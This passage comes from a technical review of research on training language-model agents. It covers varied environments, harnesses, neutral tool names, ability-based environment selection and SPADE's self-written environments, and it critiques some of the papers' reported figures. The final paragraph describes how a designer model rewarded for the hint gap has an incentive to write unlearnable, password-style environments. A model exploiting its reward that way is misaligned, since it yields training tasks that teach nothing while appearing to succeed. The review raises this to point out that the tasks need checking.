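| Second | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| Second | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
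| Second | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The extra text raised success in 11 of the 15 comparisons, in some by 7 to 10 points, and hardly affected performance in the training environment. But with the first starting version, both agents tested on Sokoban did worse with the extra text. Even with it, the agent did worse than before its training in 14 of the 15 cases.

For each row, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* also gives the relative change in total success elsewhere. For the first starting version, it reports gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but applying its formula to the numbers in its table gives about 20%, 22% and 30%. The percentages for the second version are correct.

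The researchers conclude that richer states cause better transfer. But the added text differed from state to state, so it made states more varied as well as longer. The benefit could come from the variety, as in domain randomization. Adding the same long text to every state would help separate the effects of length and variety.

The recorded attempts given to the second version affected how well it kept its performance in one environment after training in another. After training in Sokoban, the first version's success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the second version's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the second version lost more in Sokoban, which the recordings didn't include. After training in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first version's stayed at about 12.5%.

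### Environments, tasks or more attempts

A developer with a limited budget can build more environments, write more tasks for the existing ones, or let the agent attempt the same tasks more often. In October 2026, He and colleagues published an attempt to measure how much each option helps.

Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, which solved mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. An environment here is one version of the interpreter and its tools. In some versions, variables survive from one call to the next, and in others they vanish. One version cuts off printed output after 200 characters, and another refuses to load a common library. The researchers varied one quantity at a time:

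- the number of environments, from 8 to 256
- the number of tasks, from 320 to 10,240
- the number of attempts at each combination of task and environment, from 1 to 32

The researchers varied the number of environments, tasks or attempts one at a time, holding the other two at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts. When they varied environments or tasks, the total stayed at about 2 million attempts, so the model didn't get more practice when it trained on more variety.

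They converted each success rate p on the test problems into a loss, L = −ln p, and fitted the curve

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the quantity they varied and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Each doubling of D multiplies it by 2^(−α).

Suppose the model solves 30% of the test problems. Its loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. With L∞ = 0.10, the value that the researchers use, 1.10 of this is reducible. With an exponent of 0.41, doubling D multiplies this part by 0.75 and leaves 0.83. The new loss is 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of 39%. The fitted exponents give these predictions:

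| What doubles | Exponent | Reducible loss removed | Predicted success, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 39% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 36% |
| Attempts per combination | 0.11 | 7% | 33% |

He and colleagues found the same order in all 21 settings they tried, which included other models, PPO instead of GRPO, and agents for coding, websites and apps. They also found that new tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments.

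The success rates they print for the same model and kind of task don't fit these exponents, however. They come from a preliminary test that the researchers used to choose the fixed values:

| Fourfold increase | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Environments, 64 to 256 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
| Tasks, 2,600 to 10,200 | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Attempts, 2 to 8 | 25.4% | 30.6% |

With an exponent of 0.41, the first row should rise from 28% to about 47%, but it rises only to 31%. Extra attempts also helped more than extra environments here, although they used more computation. The study doesn't reconcile these figures with its fitted curves, so the exponents are a doubtful guide to how much an agent will improve, and their order is less certain than 21 consistent fits suggest.

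The researchers also used the curves to decide how to divide the training computation for a larger model with 14 billion parameters. With 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per combination, the model reached 51.3%. Using nearly all of the same amount of computation for repeated attempts gave 42.9%, but this is a weak baseline because it kept the numbers of environments and tasks small and fixed. A more balanced plan, which treated the three kinds of data as interchangeable, reached 47.3%.

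### New worlds, new structure and new content

The interpreter experiments took place in a single world, so the exponent of 0.41 measures only variation in structure. For the other kinds of agent, He and colleagues could compare structure with new worlds. They kept the total at 64 environments and divided it differently, from one world (a repository, app or site) with 64 structural variants to eight worlds with eight variants each. These are the success rates:

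| Agent | 1 world × 64 variants | 2 × 32 | 4 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.0% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Web | 24.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | – |

This is stronger evidence than the exponents, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve and the amount of training was the same in every column. The app tests, like the coding tests, put agents in unseen worlds, because each task needed at least one unseen app. The web tests reused the training sites, so part of the gain there probably came from practice on more of the tested sites.

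The benefit of adding repositories shrank quickly. Going from one to two added 4.4 points, while going from four to eight added 0.9. These results cover too few repositories to predict the effect of using a hundred.

From these and related tests, the researchers estimate an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. To measure the effect of content, they kept the structure of the interpreter environments fixed and increased only the number of random seeds, from 8 to 256. The exponent was 0.07, so doubling the number of seeds would remove only 5% of the reducible loss.

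New seeds were enough to close the generalization gap in Procgen, where the test levels differed from the training levels only in what the seeds had varied. Most of the tests of He and colleagues require transfer beyond that kind of variation. A coding agent, for example, has to find its way around an unknown repository, and practice on more bugs from a familiar one doesn't teach it to do so. In the seed experiment itself, the model had probably also seen enough varied content already, since the environment experiments used 10,240 different tasks throughout, unlike an untrained network with only 200 levels of a game.

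New worlds have a large exponent, but whether they are worth buying also depends on their price. The researchers paid $4.10 for each program-generated environment and $0.18 for each task. Outside the interpreter experiments, structure and tasks have similar exponents, so tasks are better value. By the researchers' calculation, new worlds are the best purchase up to about $40 each. They expect a repository with working tests to cost more than that, and the copies of websites in Barber and Denain's survey cost about $20,000. The limit depends on the price of everything else, so a laboratory with much larger training runs could reasonably pay more. At the scale of this study, though, few developers could afford to buy many new worlds, the most useful kind of variation.

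Generated environments were better substitutes for real data than generated tasks or attempts were. He and colleagues replaced more and more real data with generated data until results fell 5% below those from real data alone. This happened at about 9.4 generated environments for each real one, compared with 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for recorded attempts. They suggest that environments tolerate the highest ratio because their code runs at every step, which exposes many mistakes, while nothing outside the model checks the attempts it generates.

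### What a denser reward was worth

The same study varied reward density separately from the environments, which few others have done. With a dense reward, the model learned as much as it would have from 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts with an outcome reward, so eight attempts at a task were worth 11 to 17. The exponents for environments and tasks stayed the same, so a denser reward didn't make up for missing variety, and additional environments were as useful with it as without it.

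In an appendix, He and colleagues describe a finer test on the mathematics problems. A second model, trained to judge intermediate steps, gave 0, 1, 3 or 8 scores at evenly spaced points in each attempt. With k scores, the reducible loss fell in proportion to

(k + 1)^(−0.18)

Three scores per attempt would remove 22% of it. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimate of 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, because with the researchers' exponent of 0.11, the model would need almost ten times as many to remove 22% through additional attempts alone. The fitted formula also implies a success rate of 59% without any intermediate scores, nearly twice the same model's rate in the preliminary test. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size remains uncertain, and the researchers don't claim a general law for reward density.

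### Many harnesses for the same task

Developers can vary an agent's environment with far less work than building a new one by changing the agent's harness. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, returns the results of tool calls, and controls how much of the history the model can still read. Developers can change it without changing the tasks or how success is checked.

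Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a harness into five parts and had a language model write two alternatives to the original version of each:

| Part | Original | One of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Direct rules | The same rules inside a story |
| Tools | Descriptive names | Meaningless codes, with useless tools added |
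| Results | Plain output | Output wrapped in technical data |
| History | Complete | Older steps summarized |
| Procedure | Free | A plan first, then a check every three steps |

Five parts with three versions each make 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers trained on 18 of these, chosen so that any two versions of different parts, such as coded tool names and summarized history, occur together in exactly two of the 18. Each training task appeared in two similar harnesses.

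They trained two Qwen3 models on tasks that involve working with files, such as research, coding and scheduling, and tested them in 18 other combinations. They also tested them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which has a harness of its own. These are average success rates on three benchmarks after training with GRPO:

| Model | Training | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
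| 4 billion parameters | None | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| | One harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| | 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | None | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| | One harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| | 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Training with varied harnesses needed no additional attempts, and it lowered the larger model's score on one benchmark by only 0.19 points in the original harness. The models trained for 300 updates on 16 or 32 GPUs, regardless of harness.

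Part of the advantage depends on which single harness is used for comparison. The one in the table is the simplest, with complete history and clear tool names. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses. After training in the best of these, which had renamed tools, cluttered results and a shortened history, the model scored 35.8% in the unseen harnesses and 36.1% in Claude Code. Training on 18 harnesses raised those scores by 5.1 points in the unseen harnesses but only 1.1 in Claude Code. So for transfer to a real product, one demanding harness did nearly as well as 18. This fits Meta's finding that environments that give an agent more to read preserve more of its skills.

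Training on more harnesses didn't always help. Models trained on all 243 did worse than models trained on the balanced set of 18, even in harnesses outside that set. Both had the same number of updates, so the models trained on all 243 got less practice in each harness. With 16 tasks per update, 300 updates provide about 267 groups of attempts per harness when there are 18, but only about 20 when there are 243. It also mattered which 18 harnesses were used. On one benchmark, models trained on 18 randomly picked harnesses scored 47.9% in unseen combinations, against 52.8% for the balanced set.

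### Teaching a model to ignore tool names

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) looked for a way to use training to remove the reliance on tool names that Gu and colleagues had found in AgentLM. Renaming the WebShop actions "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the average reward of a smaller version of AgentLM from 78.9 to 5.5.

Varying the names during training broadens what the model has seen, but each attempt still earns its reward separately. Nothing in the reward tells the model that two differently named tools are the same. Tajdini and colleagues add this information to the training in three steps:

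1. Replace all tool names with neutral ones such as "function_01", so that the model has to read the descriptions.
2. Make a second version of each task with new neutral names, the tools in another order, and an inferior twin for every tool, for example one whose description calls it slower.
3. Penalize the model if it would choose differently in the two versions.

The penalty compares the probabilities that the model gives to matching tools. If p is a tool's probability in the second version and q its probability in the first, the penalty is

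Σ p · ln(p / q)

summed over all tools and the option of using none. Suppose the model would choose the weather tool with a probability of 0.9 in the first version and answer without a tool otherwise. In the second version, it would choose the weather tool with a probability of only 0.6. The penalty is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities matched.

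The researchers trained two Qwen models on 3,920 examples and tested them with kinds of changes that they had kept out of training. In the hardest tests, a familiar tool remained available, but a cheaper or faster one with a new name was the right choice. The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls, with the changed tasks averaged over three groups of changes:

| Training | Tool names in the test | 3 billion parameters, original → changed | 4 billion parameters, original → changed |
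|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 73.3 → 40.6 | 84.8 → 76.4 |
| Standard | Neutral | 70.7 → 49.5 | 84.6 → 73.4 |
| Varied interfaces | Neutral | 74.0 → 54.2 | 84.8 → 79.7 |
| Varied interfaces and penalty | Neutral | 74.9 → 56.1 | 85.0 → 80.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the neutral names and varied interfaces. The penalty adds 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one, though the researchers trained each version only once. The penalty also requires an extra group of attempts for every task.

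The wrong kind of variation taught the model a new shortcut, which was to choose tools by their position in the list. In one experiment, Tajdini and colleagues added a single similar tool to each training task instead of twins in random order. When they later tested the model with two equivalent tools that differed in price, it was right 70.8% of the time if the cheaper tool came first and 16.5% if the more expensive one did.

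The results were less favorable on longer tasks. On the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, the larger model trained with the penalty lost the least when the tools changed, but the model with standard training and the original names scored higher both before and after every group of changes. The method also depends on a program that translates real tool names into neutral ones whenever the agent runs. Without it, swapping the names of the two WebShop actions reduced even the specially trained AgentLM's score to zero.

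### When two environments are really different

These results make it risky to judge a training set by its number of environments. Two environments can run on different code and still look identical to the agent, as when two copies of a shop store their orders in different databases. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, which argues for training agents under many different rules, therefore defines difference by what the agent can detect. Two environments count as the same if every strategy available to the agent for probing them produces the same distribution of records of observations, actions and feedback in both. The two shops are the same environment under this definition, but a shop where orders need approval is a different one.

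In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues argued that even environments that an agent can easily tell apart may not teach it anything new. They studied agents that see images, collecting 200 kinds of environment and training agents on more and more of them with a fixed amount of computation. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and sometimes fell.

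One reason is that environments can interfere with one another. The researchers trained separate agents in single environments and one agent on a mixture, and then repeated this with the images replaced by text:

| What the agent receives | Separate agents, average | One agent trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 |

The environments had the same rules in both rows. With images, the updates from different environments more often pointed in opposite directions, so learning one environment undid part of what was learned in another. The loss with text was very small, so this objection may matter much less for the text-based agents of He and colleagues.

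Zhu and colleagues judge environments by the abilities they exercise, not by their descriptions or code. They collected 40 attempts in each environment and had a language model break these down into abilities, such as finding the position of a target. This produced a list of 72 main abilities. A program then built up a training set one environment at a time, each time adding the one with the highest value of

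λ₁·(new abilities) − λ₂·(similarity to those already chosen) − λ₃·(conflict with those already chosen)

where the three λ values are weights. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities, and agents trained on these 30 did better than agents trained on all 200. The list depends on the judgment of the language model that wrote it, so an ability that this model overlooked could be missing from the chosen set too.

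Zhu and colleagues also dealt with sparse rewards by changing the environment. Their agents seldom earned a reward because they often misread the image. In tasks with a single answer, success rose from 13.5% to 31.7% when the environment also described the important facts in words. The researchers started training with this help and gradually withdrew it, much as the shaped grid worlds of Co-Reyes and colleagues began with food nearby. This made training more stable than increasing only the size of the puzzles did.

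### Environments that the model writes itself

A fixed collection also stops being useful once the agent has mastered it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one language model both write training environments and learn to solve them. As the designer, it writes a complete environment as a Python program, including the rules, the reward and the check for success. It also writes a hint. As the agent, it then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is

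average return with the hint − average return without it

If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the designer receives a reward of 0.5. This reward is a version of regret in which the hint replaces PAIRED's second agent, so the designer again receives nothing for environments that are impossible or already mastered.

Liu and colleagues give the designer a record of earlier environments and documents from a large text corpus as inspiration, to keep it from repeating itself. On eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, a model with 30 billion parameters scored an average of 5.3 points higher when trained on the self-written environments than when trained on the best of the fixed collections they compared. In a separate experiment with tools, training raised the same model's score by 5.7 points on one test of long tool-use tasks and by 13.9 on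 another.

The measure has the same weakness that regret had in the mazes with two identical doors. If an environment requires a random password that the hint reveals, the difference in return is as large as possible, but the agent can't learn anything from practicing. A designer rewarded for this difference has an incentive to write such environments, so someone still has to check that the generated tasks can be solved by skill.
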